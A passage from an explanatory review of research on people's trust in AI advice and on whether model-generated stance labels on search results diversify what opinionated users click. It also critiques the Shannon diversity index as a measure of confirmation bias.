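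Users who trust an AI more will accept more of its advice that contradicts their own views. This looks like open-mindedness if the AI is right and automation bias if it is wrong, so higher trust is not evidence of less bias or better judgment. Ha and Kim's findings concern trust and bias, and don't establish that people made more accurate decisions.

### Labelling search results

People may read one-sidedly because they can't tell what view a page takes until they open it. If so, labels showing each page's view could help them find the other side. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (Wu, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 203 people who had strong views on atheism, school uniforms or intellectual property rights.

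A language model had classified each search result as against, neutral or in favour. Some participants saw the results without these labels, some saw them with the labels, and some also saw the words that had most influenced the model's classification. The researchers used only results that the model had labelled correctly. For half the participants, the top four results opposed their view, and for the rest, the top four were neutral.

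To measure how varied each person's clicks were, the researchers used the Shannon index:

diversity = −(a ln a + n ln n + f ln f)

Here a, n and f are the shares of clicks on results against, neutral and in favour, and a share of zero adds nothing. The index is 0 if all the clicks are of one kind and about 1.10 if they are evenly divided among the three. When neutral results came first, average diversity was 0.24 with ordinary results, 0.55 with labels, and 0.63 with labels and highlighted words. When opposing results came first, it was about 0.52 with ordinary results and about 0.64 with labels and highlighted words. Adding highlighting to the labels made no clear difference.

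People can click on more varied results without showing less confirmation bias. Those with ordinary results clicked on more neutral ones, and the index counts neutral as another viewpoint. Someone who favours school uniforms and opens four neutral pages scores 0. If labels lead her to open three pages in favour and one neutral page instead, she scores 0.56, even though her reading has become more one-sided. A better measure is the share of agreeing pages among the non-neutral ones she opens. Wu and colleagues recorded this balance but tested their hypotheses with the index.

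The labels had no detectable effect on opinions. In every group, people's answers changed by an average of 1.1 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change would probably have happened without searching, because participants started at one end of the scale and could move only towards the middle. It is also unclear whether their opinions should have changed more, since the task had no right answer.
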